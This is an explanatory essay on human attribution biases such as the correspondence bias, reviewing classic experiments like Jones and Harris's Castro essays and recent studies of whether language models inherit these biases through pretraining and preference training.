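# Human attribution biases and rationalizations in language models trained on human text

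## Why does it matter how a language model explains human behavior?

In social psychology, an attribution is an explanation of why someone did something. People make attributions constantly and act on them. A manager who attributes a missed deadline to laziness treats the employee differently from one who attributes it to a sick child. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now make attributions too, for instance when a user asks why a friend stopped calling, or when a model has to guess what someone wants from a two-line request. The Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) points to an essay by the center's faculty director, Jonathan Zittrain, on the policy questions raised by such assumptions about users. Models learned to explain people mostly from text that people wrote, so if people explain behavior in biased ways, the models may have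 learned the same biases.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, gave language models short stories with bad outcomes and asked how much responsibility and blame each character bears. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader and a soldier under his command both know about the workers, but the platoon leader picks that building anyway, and the strike injures the workers. An observer could explain the soldier's actions by his disposition, such as callousness, or by his situation, such as the order he was given. A disposition is a lasting trait, attitude or value that makes some acts more likely, and a situation is the circumstances, pressures and constraints under which a person acts. People often infer a disposition that matches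 the act even when the situation could explain it, which psychologists call the correspondence bias.

The soldier may explain the act himself. His motive is what moved him, perhaps fear of punishment. His stated reason is the explanation he gives, perhaps that he trusted his officer's judgment, and it may or may not be his motive. If he came up with that reason afterwards, and it makes the act look decent but did not cause it, it is a rationalization. All of these judgments draw on folk psychology, the everyday assumptions by which people explain behavior through beliefs, desires and character.

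### The same behavior fits many goals

Some AI researchers want machines to work out what people want by watching what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a machine uses observed behavior to infer a reward function, which scores how good the person considers each action in each circumstance. Researchers usually assume that people act optimally, or optimally apart from random slips. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this assumption and traces it to the economists' tradition of revealed preference, which infers preferences from choices. A research brief from IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, objects that people's actions may not reflect their actual desires.

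*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks what a machine could infer about a person's preferences without knowing in advance how rational the person is. The paper models the person as a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*, which turns *R* into behavior and contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. The behavior is a policy, π, which lists what the person does in every state of the world, so *p*(*R*) = π. The machine has to recover *R* from π, which the paper assumes it knows perfectly, although no real observer does.

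Their small example is a poker hand. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house with the cards on the table, and only one possible hand of Bob's would beat it. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to win Bob's affection, take his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning cards, and call so that he will win big and feel flattered. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is sensible under either one, given what Alice believes in each case.

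The general proof is short. A planner can be any function from goals to behavior, so for any goal there is a planner that turns it into what Alice did. In the simplest reading, the planner ignores the goal, and Alice wants nothing and calls by reflex. In another, she wants to make exactly the moves she makes, for their own sake. A third reading is more troubling. If Alice wants *R* and pursues it with planner *p*, then an Alice who wants the opposite of *R*, and whose planner reliably picks what is worst for her goal, behaves identically, because (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). Every observation fits all of these readings equally well.

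Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not rule out the silly readings. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Applying the planner to the reward function yields the behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. The silly pairs add only a line or two to a description of the behavior, which puts them close to the minimum. A believable pair needs more information because it must specify how strong each of the person's biases is, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Flipping two signs adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the opposite of the true goal is about as simple as the true goal.

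The formal results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the believable pair is complex, and they support this with qualitative arguments. The sign flip does not depend on the conjecture, though, and a machine that served the opposite of what people want would be about as bad as a machine can be. They also borrow a theorem showing that if the machine cannot rule out any goal, then whatever it does, there is some goal under which it causes at least half of the greatest loss that any policy could cause.

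One could watch Alice play more hands, including some in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice for a human Alice, but only because the observer already assumes a great deal about what people want and how they go wrong. They call these beliefs about which acts express a person's goals and which are mistakes "normative assumptions", and they can't be derived from behavior alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree on who is being foolish.

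Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, records their purchases, and infers that they really like the product. Deciding whether a purchase reflects the buyer's values or only the pressure of the advertisement is an attribution problem, like deciding whether the soldier is callous or under orders. If the observer blames the situation, the act stops counting as evidence about the person's goals. A machine that tends to attribute behavior to character will therefore mistake some of what people do under pressure for what they want.

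### Text as a source of the missing assumptions

By February 2023, Armstrong had proposed getting the assumptions from language models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had questioned whether the 2017 result mattered in practice. He pointed to a game that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. It would be ridiculous to suppose that Kasparov was trying to lose and failed. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong agreed, but answered that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter and had sometimes failed because she missed the trick he left open for her. Kasparov wants to win when he plays in public for $700,000, but he probably does not play his strongest chess at home against his daughter for 700,000 Monopoly dollars. Both kinds of dollar are colorful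 pieces of paper, and a machine that only observes the moves cannot tell which kind matters. Armstrong argued that language models have absorbed descriptions of such differences from human text, so one can ask them.

Armstrong gave GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, a prompt in which Kasparov played Deep Blue for the prize money and made a weak queen move, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did, and cited the money and the prestige. When the opponent was instead a young daughter "who he was trying to encourage to play chess," GPT-3 answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game than about winning. In another test, the narrator grew red in the face and shouted insults at some people. GPT-3 did not attribute to the narrator any wish to help them, and it described circumstances in which the insults might be meant as help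 only when Armstrong asked whether any existed.

These few prompts are an early illustration, and the one about the daughter made the inference easier by nearly stating the motive that GPT-3 was supposed to infer. A commenter under the post got the same results from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, while the original version gave "creative but unhelpful" answers. So the pretrained model may already contain the assumptions but need further training to express them in a usable form.

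Yu and colleagues provide better evidence that models have absorbed folk psychology. They asked 32 models 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, and found that the models partly agreed with human judgments, with larger models agreeing more. They also looked inside the models for five considerations central to attribution theory: whether the person meant the act, acted freely, could have foreseen the outcome, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. Simple classifiers could detect some of these in the models' internal states, and when the researchers pushed those states in the corresponding direction, the verdicts tended to shift as the theory predicts. The human judgments came from two psychology experts, and the benchmark keeps only the questions on which both gave the same answer, so it leaves out the most contestable cases. More importantly, the benchmark measures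 agreement with people, so a model that matched the experts perfectly would also match their errors.

SoerenMind raised a similar worry in reply to Armstrong, in *All of SoerenMind's Comments + Replies*. (SoerenMind is apparently Mindermann, since he calls the 2017 result "our paper.") Asking a model to infer goals from behavior seemed unreliable to him. Texts of the form "he did X, so he must have wanted Y" are rare, he wrote, and, more importantly, they are inaccurate or incomplete, because human goals are hard to put into words. Behavior is easier to describe, so he suggested having the model predict what a person with a given goal would do, then searching for the goals that best predict what the person did. Armstrong replied that he had in mind asking the model a series of questions about what it guesses a person's preferences are, how one could check the guess, and what further information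 it would need.

SoerenMind's claim about rarity looks weaker than his claim about accuracy. He gave no count, and people write a great deal about each other's conduct. Yu and colleagues drew half of their material from a Reddit forum where users describe their quarrels and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The claim about accuracy is harder to answer, because if the accounts are wrong in a consistent direction, training a model on more of them reinforces the error.

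### How a bias could pass from people to a model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Suppose that writers who describe a man pushing to the front of a line mostly go on to call him rude, and seldom mention the train he was about to miss. A model that predicts "rude" then does well regardless of the man's motive, because training compares its prediction only with the text. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) suggests that models trained on human writing "may implicitly mimic" the way people assign behavior to personal or situational causes.

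In a later stage, people compare the model's answers, and developers train it toward the ones these raters prefer. Raters who find it natural to explain behavior by character will tend to choose such explanations over ones based on circumstances. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, observes that developers rarely make explicit what role these judgments are supposed to play. In one role he describes, raters supply evidence about some fact. If that fact is why people act as they do, an error the raters share will look like good evidence.

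The two stages multiply. Developers commonly train a separate reward model to score answers as the raters would, and then adjust the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from its pretrained state. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the result:

probability after tuning ∝ probability after pretraining × exp(β × reward)

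Here β sets how strongly the scores count. In a hypothetical example, pretraining makes an explanation from character three times as likely as one from circumstances. If the reward model scores both the same, the odds stay at three to one. If it scores character enough higher to double the odds, they become six to one. To make the odds even, it would have to score circumstances enough higher to cut the odds to a third, which is a lot to expect when the raters share the habits of the people who wrote the text.

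Reward models also start out as pretrained language models, and they keep some of the pretrained model's tendencies. Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The models scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. A Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers found the same split in the underlying pretrained models, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

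Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached a similar view of reasoning biases in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They trained separate copies of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each model's instruction data (examples of requests with good answers), with three runs per combination, and scored every resulting model on 32 biases. Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data. The pattern also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had trained.

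Together, the two studies make it plausible that a bias from pretraining survives later training, but they leave open whether models have a bias about motives in the first place. One of the 32 biases was the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underrate situations as causes of what other people do. The OLMo and T5 models scored between −0.07 and 0.06 for this bias on a scale from −1 to 1, which is essentially no bias in either direction. They are small models from an earlier generation, and the later training in that experiment used instruction data, with no human ratings. Christian and colleagues studied a preference for certain values, which is quite different from explaining behavior.

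If a model's explanations of behavior are biased, it could have inherited the bias in two ways. It may have learned from a distorted record of motives. Donors write about the cause they gave to and seldom about the neighbors who were watching, so a model could reason faultlessly from everything donors have written and still underestimate how many gave for show. SoerenMind's point about inaccurate texts applies to this kind of bias. The model may also have learned a biased way of drawing inferences. For example, a writer may report that a soldier acted under orders and threat, and still conclude that the soldier is callous. A model that has learned to make this inference will repeat it on a new story, even if the story includes all the relevant facts.

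The same sentence in the training text can both distort a model's record of why people act and teach it a faulty way of inferring character. "He gave because he is generous" may misstate the donor's motive, and it is also an example of inferring character from an act. Experiments can separate the two problems better. Suppose a prompt states all the relevant circumstances of a soldier's action, and adding an order to the story barely changes the model's estimate of his character. The error is then in the inference, because the prompt supplied the record. If the model misjudges how common a motive is among donors in general, a distorted record alone could explain the error. Better data on what people actually chose might correct that record, but it would do much less for a model that infers character from every choice it reads about.

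## Is it an error to read character from constrained behavior?

A soldier helps carry out a strike under orders, and an observer who knows about the orders still thinks he is a little more callous than the average soldier. Social psychologists long treated this kind of judgment as a mistake. Some now argue that it can be reasonable, because a few soldiers would have refused, so those who obeyed are not quite a random sample of soldiers. The dispute matters for language models because a model can inherit a human error only if people make that error.

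### Essays for and against Castro

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) asked 51 psychology students at Duke University to read an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimate what its writer really thought of Castro. The essay was supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. Each participant's essay either defended or attacked Castro, and the exam question printed with it either assigned the writer a side or let him choose. Participants then predicted how the writer would respond to ten statements about Cuba, and these predictions gave a score from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him).

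The researchers mainly wanted to test whether a writer's freedom of choice matters more to observers when the opinion is unusual, but the paper became famous for a by-product of that test. When the exam question dictated the side, participants still rated the writer of the pro-Castro essay at 44 on average and the writer of the anti-Castro essay at 23.

Jones and Harris ran a second experiment in case some participants had not paid attention or had not believed the story about the exam. This time the text was a debater's opening speech, and a team adviser had assigned the side. Some participants first had to write a speech for an assigned side themselves, to experience what it was like, but this made no systematic difference to their ratings. In a third experiment, 121 men listened to taped speeches about racial segregation by a speaker from Georgia or New Jersey. The speaker had received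 a list of ready-made arguments, so a fluent speech was weaker evidence that he had thought the position through.

| Experiment | Free choice: speech for / against | Assigned side: speech for / against | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam essay | 59.6 / 17.4 | 44.1 / 22.9 | 50% |
| Castro, debate speech | 57.7 / 22.9 | 41.3 / 23.7 | 51% |
| Segregation, northern speaker | 37.7 / 90.1 | 59.7 / 89.5 | 57% |
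| Segregation, southern speaker | 28.9 / 80.8 | 47.9 / 73.2 | 49% |

The segregation scores run from 15 to 105, and a high score means opposition to segregation. The last column shows the gap between the two assigned speeches divided by the gap between the two freely chosen ones. In all four rows, learning that someone else had picked the side removed roughly half of the speech's effect on the judgment. Participants took the assignment into account but still treated the speech as some evidence.

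In the second experiment, some debaters gave a balanced speech even though they had been told to defend or attack Castro. Participants rated these debaters' support for Castro at 33 when the instructions were to defend him and about 40 when they were to attack him, so they clearly took the instructions into account. Yet they rated a debater who gave a balanced speech when told to attack Castro as no more favorable to him than one who defended him as instructed. Jones and Harris took this as a further sign that people give instructions too little weight.

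The researchers hesitated to call this inference irrational. The author could in principle have refused, and even an obedient author decides how to argue and how hard to try. They would have expected no gap if someone had merely read out a prepared text under strong pressure. But participants who read the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at only 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. These participants seem to have known that he had little choice and drawn a conclusion about him anyway.

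### The quiz game

Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977), in *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*, looked for the same tendency in judgments of ability. They paired Stanford students, 18 pairs of men and 18 of women. One member of each pair wrote difficult general-knowledge questions and the other tried to answer them. Questioners could draw on anything they knew, so the game showed what they knew and what the contestants didn't. According to 1cademy's *Quizmaster Study Findings*, a page of study notes, contestants got only four questions in ten right, and both they and outside observers rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, though the questioners did not rate themselves higher.

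Politeness may explain some of this. *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996) replicated the effect in Australia and proposed that players were following a norm of modesty, which would lead contestants to praise the other player and questioners to avoid boasting. An outside observer has no such reason to be modest, so the proposal better explains the players' ratings than the observers'.

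Walker, Christenfeld and Vul defend the observers in *Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist*. From five studies, they conclude that people in this task have surprisingly accurate beliefs about the questioner's advantage and reason from them without bias. But those beliefs cannot be fully accurate if observers keep rating questioners higher on average. Chance decided who asked the questions, so questioners as a group know no more than contestants. Observers with exactly correct beliefs would sometimes favor the questioner and sometimes the contestant, but would rate the two roles equally on average over many games. Observers who keep favoring questioners are most likely misjudging how easy it is to stump another person with questions of one's own choosing, though their reasoning from that misjudgment may still be sound.

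### Pressure to give a judgment

Critics of the essay experiments object that the method pushes participants into giving a judgment. Jones and Harris told participants that the study was about whether people can judge personality and attitudes "on the basis of very limited information," then gave them an essay and asked for ten ratings. Participants who thought an assigned essay revealed nothing still had to give numbers. They might also have assumed that researchers would not hand out an essay unless it helped with the task. In ordinary life, they might have said that they had no idea what the author believed.

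A defender can answer that having to guess does not explain why participants' guesses followed the essay. Had they ignored the essay and relied on what students generally think, their guesses would have been about the same whichever essay they read. The gap in guesses also persisted across different topics, settings and cover stories.

This answer addresses forced guessing but not the assumption that the essay must be relevant. A cooperative participant who makes that assumption will let the essay influence his guess, and the later experiments still presented the speech as material for judging the speaker. To separate cooperation from belief, researchers would have to warn participants that the essay might be useless, or let them decline to answer. The objection also applies to language models, since asking a model to rate the character of a person described in a prompt creates the same pressure.

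### The pattern and Ross's explanation of it

The essay experiments established a pattern called the correspondence bias. Lee Ross, first author on the quiz study, proposed an explanation for it in a separate 1977 paper and called it the fundamental attribution error. He held that observers mistakenly believe situations are weak causes of behavior and dispositions are strong ones. Many writers use the two names interchangeably, but one can accept that the pattern exists and reject Ross's explanation.

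Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) review many rival explanations in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*. Jones himself later suggested that observers start from the behavior and then adjust too little for the situation. In other accounts, people infer traits automatically and often don't make the effort to correct for circumstances. Observers may also overlook the situation altogether, or have unrealistic expectations of how people behave in it. One group of critics rejects the division into situation and disposition. A student who writes the assigned essay to please his instructor is also acting on a disposition, though not the one the experimenters had in mind.

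Ross's explanation is often taught together with the actor-observer asymmetry, the claim that people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's acts by disposition. In a 2006 meta-analysis of the published studies, Bertram Malle found an average effect of zero after correcting for possible publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often. The asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones, so people may blame circumstances for their own failures and credit themselves for their successes. For decades, textbooks had relied on a handful of supportive studies and left out a larger number with null or opposite results.

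Malle reached a mixed conclusion about the fundamental attribution error. He saw no good support for the claim that observers prefer dispositions to situations when they explain why someone acted. The evidence did not contradict a narrower claim, that observers infer lasting traits from what a person does in a given situation. The essay experiments concern the narrower claim, because participants estimated the author's attitude and nobody asked them why he had written the essay. Most would probably have answered that the exam question told him to, and they could still have suspected that he liked Castro.

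### What an assigned essay reveals

The case for calling these inferences errors assumes that the situation would have made almost anyone behave the same way. If a light bulb fails to come on during a power cut, we learn nothing about the bulb, because even a good one would have stayed dark. A pro-Castro essay written at gunpoint in a Cuban prison is similarly uninformative about its writer. Walker and colleagues argue that researchers treated an exam question as if it were equally constraining, although few situations are. They cite a 1980 study in which Steven Sherman instructed university students to write in support of a controversial school policy, and fewer than 70 percent complied.

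If some people refuse, those who comply may differ from the rest. Suppose that an observer believes 30 percent of students support Castro. She also believes that an instruction to defend him will get a defense from 95 percent of his supporters and 70 percent of his opponents. (All the figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 students with this assignment, 285 of the 300 supporters write the essay, and so do 490 of the 700 opponents. That makes 775 pro-Castro essays, of which supporters wrote 285. On reading one of them, the observer should raise her estimate that the author supports Castro from 0.30 to 0.37:

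(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.775 ≈ 0.37

If everyone complies, supporters write 300 of the 1,000 essays, and her estimate should stay at 0.30. Ignoring the evidence completely, which psychologists call full discounting, is therefore right when the situation compels everyone. If the students had a free choice, and 90 percent of supporters but only 10 percent of opponents wrote in Castro's favor, supporters would account for 270 of 340 essays, and her estimate should rise to 0.79. So a sensible observer with these beliefs would show roughly the same pattern as in the experiments, drawing a strong conclusion from the chosen essay and a weaker one from the assigned essay.

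The result depends on the difference between the two compliance rates. If 70 percent of Castro's supporters and 70 percent of his opponents complied, and the rest failed to because they were lazy or ill, the essay would again be no evidence of the writer's view of Castro. Sherman's figure shows that instructions do not compel everyone, but the overall rate does not show that those who refused held different views from those who complied. They probably did, since people who find a position repugnant have an extra reason to refuse.

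*When One Cause Casts Doubt on Another*, by Morris and Larrick (1995), worked out the general argument. Morris and Larrick also repeated the Castro study and asked participants to estimate probabilities, such as how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write the essay if forced. Walker and colleagues report that participants expected about 85 percent compliance on average, and that their conclusions about the author were consistent with their own estimates. This is better evidence for the defense than the arithmetic alone, because it ties the inference to what participants believed. But the paper had little influence. A review from the same year, which held that these inferences defy logic, has eight times as many citations.

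### Adding up situation and disposition

Morris and Larrick treated everything as a matter of yes or no: a person supports Castro or does not, and an instructor assigns the side or does not. Walker and colleagues allow for degrees. In their example a museum visitor passes a donation jar, possibly while a guide is watching, and the question is how generous she must be if she gives. Their model is

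log(a/(1−a)) = s + d

Here *a* is the probability that the person donates. The model uses the natural logarithm of the odds, *a*/(1−*a*), so that the influences on the act add together. The strength of the situation, *s*, is positive if circumstances encourage the act, negative if they discourage it, and zero if they do neither. The person's disposition toward the act, *d*, works the same way. With nobody watching (*s* = 0), a visitor with *d* = 0 donates half the time, and one with *d* = 1 donates 73 percent of the time. If the guide's stare raises *s* to 1.5, the second visitor donates 92 percent of the time.

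Behavior depends only on the sum of the visitor's disposition and the pressure of the situation. A 92 percent chance of donating could come from a mildly generous visitor being watched sternly, or from a very generous one (*d* = 2.5) whom nobody is watching. To tell these apart, an observer needs outside knowledge, such as how often people donate when they are alone. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a problem with the same structure, in which an observer tries to infer goals from behavior.

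An observer who sees a donation and knows *s* can infer *d* by starting with a belief about how generosity varies in the population and updating it by Bayes' rule, as in the essay example. Suppose that *d* averages 0 across visitors, with a standard deviation of 1. A donation that nobody encouraged should raise her estimate of the visitor's *d* to about 0.4. The estimate should rise to about 0.8 if circumstances strongly discouraged giving (*s* = −3), and to less than 0.1 if they strongly encouraged it (*s* = 3). It always stays above 0, because a few people would have kept their money even under strong encouragement.

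Walker and colleagues compare this ideal observer with people in four sets of classic results. For the Castro essays, they assume that an assignment has a strength of 2, which is enough to make 88 percent of neutral students comply. They also assume that attitudes vary widely, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Under these assumptions, the ideal observer, like the participants, infers an attitude from assigned essays, but a weaker one than from chosen essays.

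In a 1971 study by Jones and others, participants read an essay on legalizing marijuana after learning whether its author was broadly conservative or liberal. Whether he had chosen his side hardly affected their judgment of him when the essay took the side they expected. When it took the other side, they changed their minds about him more if he had chosen it than if it had been assigned. The study also found that when the author had no choice, participants took a weak essay for legalization as a sign that he opposed it. The ideal observer would draw the same conclusion, since even a neutral author assigned that side should have written a stronger essay.

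George Quattrone's 1982 experiment is the hardest to reconcile with Ross's explanation because it reversed the usual task. Participants read an essay on marijuana, learned what the author already thought, and estimated how much pressure the experimenters had put on him to take one side. They inferred pressure toward the essay's position even when the author already agreed with it, so that his own opinion could explain the essay. They inferred more when he had no prior opinion. People who always overrate disposition and underrate the situation should not do this. In the model, the result needs no special explanation because *s* and *d* play identical roles in the sum. A known disposition does not guarantee the act, so the act still provides some information about the situation.

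The fits are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Walker and colleagues chose plausible values instead of estimating them, and they claim to match only the direction of the results, not their exact size. Nearly any values produce partial discounting. By their calculation, the bias vanishes only when the situation is so strong that more than 98 percent of people comply. But the size of the bias depends on the values chosen. Under the paper's assumptions, a rough calculation puts the gap between assigned essays at about three-fifths of the gap between chosen ones, near the half that Jones and Harris found. If attitudes had a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.5, it would be about one-third, and participants would look biased. Nobody measured how varied the 1967 participants thought student opinion was, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they inferred too much from the assigned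 essays.

A later experiment by Walker and Vul avoided some of this freedom. One group of people estimated how many throwers would land a coin in various containers, from a shot glass to a paddling pool. A separate group then judged the skill of a person who had hit or missed. The first group's estimates of difficulty predicted the second group's judgments of skill, in line with the model. But tossing coins is very different from politics or generosity, and nobody had checked the estimates against real throws.

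### What would still be bias

Under the probabilistic account, inferring something about a person from constrained behavior is not in itself an error, but observers can still go wrong, for example by contradicting themselves. Take the observer who believes that 30 percent of students support Castro, and that 95 percent of supporters and 70 percent of opponents would write the assigned essay. If she concludes that there is a 0.60 probability that the essay's writer supports Castro, her conclusion does not follow from her beliefs. To justify it, she would have to think that only about 27 percent of opponents comply. Her own figures are enough to find this mistake, without any knowledge of Castro or students.

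An observer can also reason correctly from false beliefs about the situation. If 94 percent of opponents would write the essay, the right answer is close to 0.30, but an observer who thinks that 70 percent would do so will correctly calculate 0.37. Detecting this mistake requires counting how many people actually comply under the same pressure. Observers can also overestimate compliance, which may lead them to infer too little about character. Morris and Larrick's participants expected about 85 percent compliance, while about 67 percent of Sherman's students complied, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different essays and different students.

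Walker and colleagues regard false beliefs of this kind as mistakes about particular situations, not as a fundamental flaw in social reasoning. They also concede that if a model fits only because it assumes that people systematically underrate situations, it merely restates the correspondence bias in the language of probability. That concession seems right, and it makes the account less reassuring. If people underestimate the force of an order and wrongly conclude that a soldier is callous, the soldier is still misjudged, even if they reasoned well from their mistaken belief.

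The older verdict could still be right if participants believed that the assignment left the author no choice but still inferred the author's attitude from the text. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that this would produce the same results, but consider it less likely because it requires two errors and their account requires none. The low freedom rating in Jones and Harris's second experiment gives this possibility some support. But a rating of 2.08 out of 7 is not a compliance rate, and a participant could easily think both that a debater had very little choice and that one in ten would have refused.

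A fair test would ask the same observer how common the attitude is, how many people with and without it would comply, and what she concludes about this author. Jones and Harris recorded observers' conclusions and how free they thought the author was, but not the probabilities needed to tell whether those conclusions were too strong. Researchers can ask a language model all of these questions and compare its compliance estimates with how many people actually complied.

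## Do language models overrate character and underrate circumstances?

A direct test would show a model the same act done under more and less pressure and measure how much its judgment of the person's character changes. Researchers have mostly used less direct tests, asking models to choose between causes inside and outside a person, to explain an act as the person who did it or as an onlooker, and to assign blame to people who followed orders. The results are mixed, partly because the tests measure different things.

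### People or circumstances as causes

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave models one-line reports of a success or a failure, such as a student winning a national math competition, and four explanations to choose from. Effort and ability are causes inside the person, while luck and the difficulty of the task are outside causes. The researchers took the probability that the model assigned to each option and calculated

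d = (p(effort) + p(ability)) − (p(difficulty) + p(luck))

A model that gives effort 0.5, ability 0.2, difficulty 0.2 and luck 0.1 has a *d* of 0.4. A positive value means that the model attributes the outcome more to the person than to circumstances, and a negative value means the reverse. The 140,000 prompts came from 400 templates in ten areas of life, and the names in the prompts signaled the person's gender, race, religion and nationality.

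The three main models differed in how they explained success and failure. Aya Expanse, the smallest, has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It mostly explained both by difficulty and luck, and chose ability least. Qwen, with 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, relied most on effort and least on difficulty. Raj and colleagues describe this as a trend with size, but the models also have different developers and training data, so size may not be the cause.

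*Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* also found small models leaning toward circumstances. The study used versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers described the task of deciding whether a message sent during a disaster asks for help or offers it. They then asked each model 200 times whether causes in the person or in the environment matter more for this task. In the researchers' view, the person matters more, because the task is to work out what the writer wanted. All three models gave the person less weight than the researchers thought appropriate.

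The researchers call this a social-attribution bias, and it runs opposite to the fundamental attribution error. But they asked the models what a classification task requires, not why somebody did something. A model could answer the first question badly and still explain people's conduct well.

The study's other evidence comes from how Llama 3 classified messages. One message offered a link to anyone with horses that needed shelter from a wildfire, and Llama 3 classified it as a request for help. The researchers then had the model write a sentence about the user's goal and gave it that sentence as a hint. With the hint, Llama 3 classified the message as an offer. Such hints raised its macro-F1 score from 80.8 to 88.7 on messages about one wildfire and from 82.5 to 86.2 on messages about another. Macro-F1 has a maximum of 100 and counts rare and common categories equally. The researchers infer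 that the model had been neglecting causes within the person, such as goals.

A simpler explanation is that small models classify a message better after restating it in plain words. In a second task, the models sorted messages about floods by theme. The hint was a summary of the message, meant to draw attention to the situation. That hint also helped, with Mistral's scores rising from 81.0 to 82.8 for one flood and from 83.6 to 84.8 for the other. It would be odd for more attention to circumstances to help a model that already generally favored them. Giving the summary in the first task and the goal in the second would show whether the content of the hint matters. Wanting to pass on a link is also a momentary aim, which tells us little about the sender's lasting character.

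The same distinction weakens the evidence that Raj and colleagues' larger models prefer to explain outcomes by character. Effort is internal to a person but need not be a disposition, since someone can work hard for one exam and coast through the next. Llama 3.3 preferred effort to ability when it explained success. Saying that a student won because she practiced for months describes what she did more than what she is like. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that adding effort and ability together could hide such patterns.

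They also acknowledge that their stories have no correct answer. A report that someone won a math competition gives no information about the other entrants or the exam, so nobody can say what the right value of *d* is. It may well be positive, because people who win national competitions are usually able and usually practice. In their single-person stories, the models tended to attribute success to the person and failure to circumstances. This is a rather charitable way to judge strangers, and for failure it is again the opposite of the fundamental attribution error.

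Comparing groups doesn't require knowing the correct explanation, because the story stays the same and only the name changes. Raj and colleagues conclude that models give marginalized groups less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are more mixed. The models used effort and ability to explain outcomes more often for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men of the same groups. They mostly used circumstances to explain outcomes for both White and Black men, and they often attributed the failures of Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to something about the person. So a name alone can change how a model explains an outcome, but the changes don't divide simply between majorities and minorities.

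### A second failure and a change of role

Raj and colleagues also told the models about two people who attempted the same task and had the same outcome. They wanted to know whether one person's identity affects how a model explains the other's result, but the pairs can also test how models treat circumstances, because if a second person fails at the same task, the task was probably hard.

Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, and that people fail 80 percent of hard tasks and 20 percent of easy ones. (These figures are invented.) After one failure, the probability that the task was hard is 0.80. After two independent failures, it is

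(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.34 ≈ 0.94

When the second person fails, an observer who reasons this way should attribute the outcome more to the task's difficulty. All three models instead attributed it more to the person. A second success suggests that the task was easy, but Aya and Llama again shifted toward the person, and only Qwen shifted toward circumstances. Raj and colleagues count Qwen's shift as undesirable because it gives a successful person less credit, but by this reasoning it is the sensible response.

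The shift in explanations of failure is the study's best evidence that models underrate circumstances, but it is indirect. Adding a second person makes the prompt longer and introduces a second name, and either could affect the probabilities for reasons unrelated to difficulty. A better version would keep two people in every story and change only whether the second one failed.

In a third set of prompts, which Raj and colleagues call actor-observer, a bystander gives an explanation before the model does. Despite the label, this does not test the actor-observer asymmetry, because the model never explains an act of its own. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, did put models in the roles of both actor and observer. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 tests per bias, using five versions of each of 200 situations in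 which a manager has to make a decision. Each test consists of two nearly identical prompts, which the model answers separately. In what they call the fundamental attribution error test, the prompts differ only in whether the model is the person who acted or someone observing that person.

The score compares the two answers. In its usual form it is

m = k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the points that the model chose on the answer scale, and *k* is 1 or −1, depending on the order of the options. Answers of 5 and 4 on a seven-point scale give a score of 0.2. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, averaged 0.18 for this bias on a scale from −1 to 1. That is modest next to its 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. An average of 0.18 could come from a small shift in most tests or a large shift in a few.

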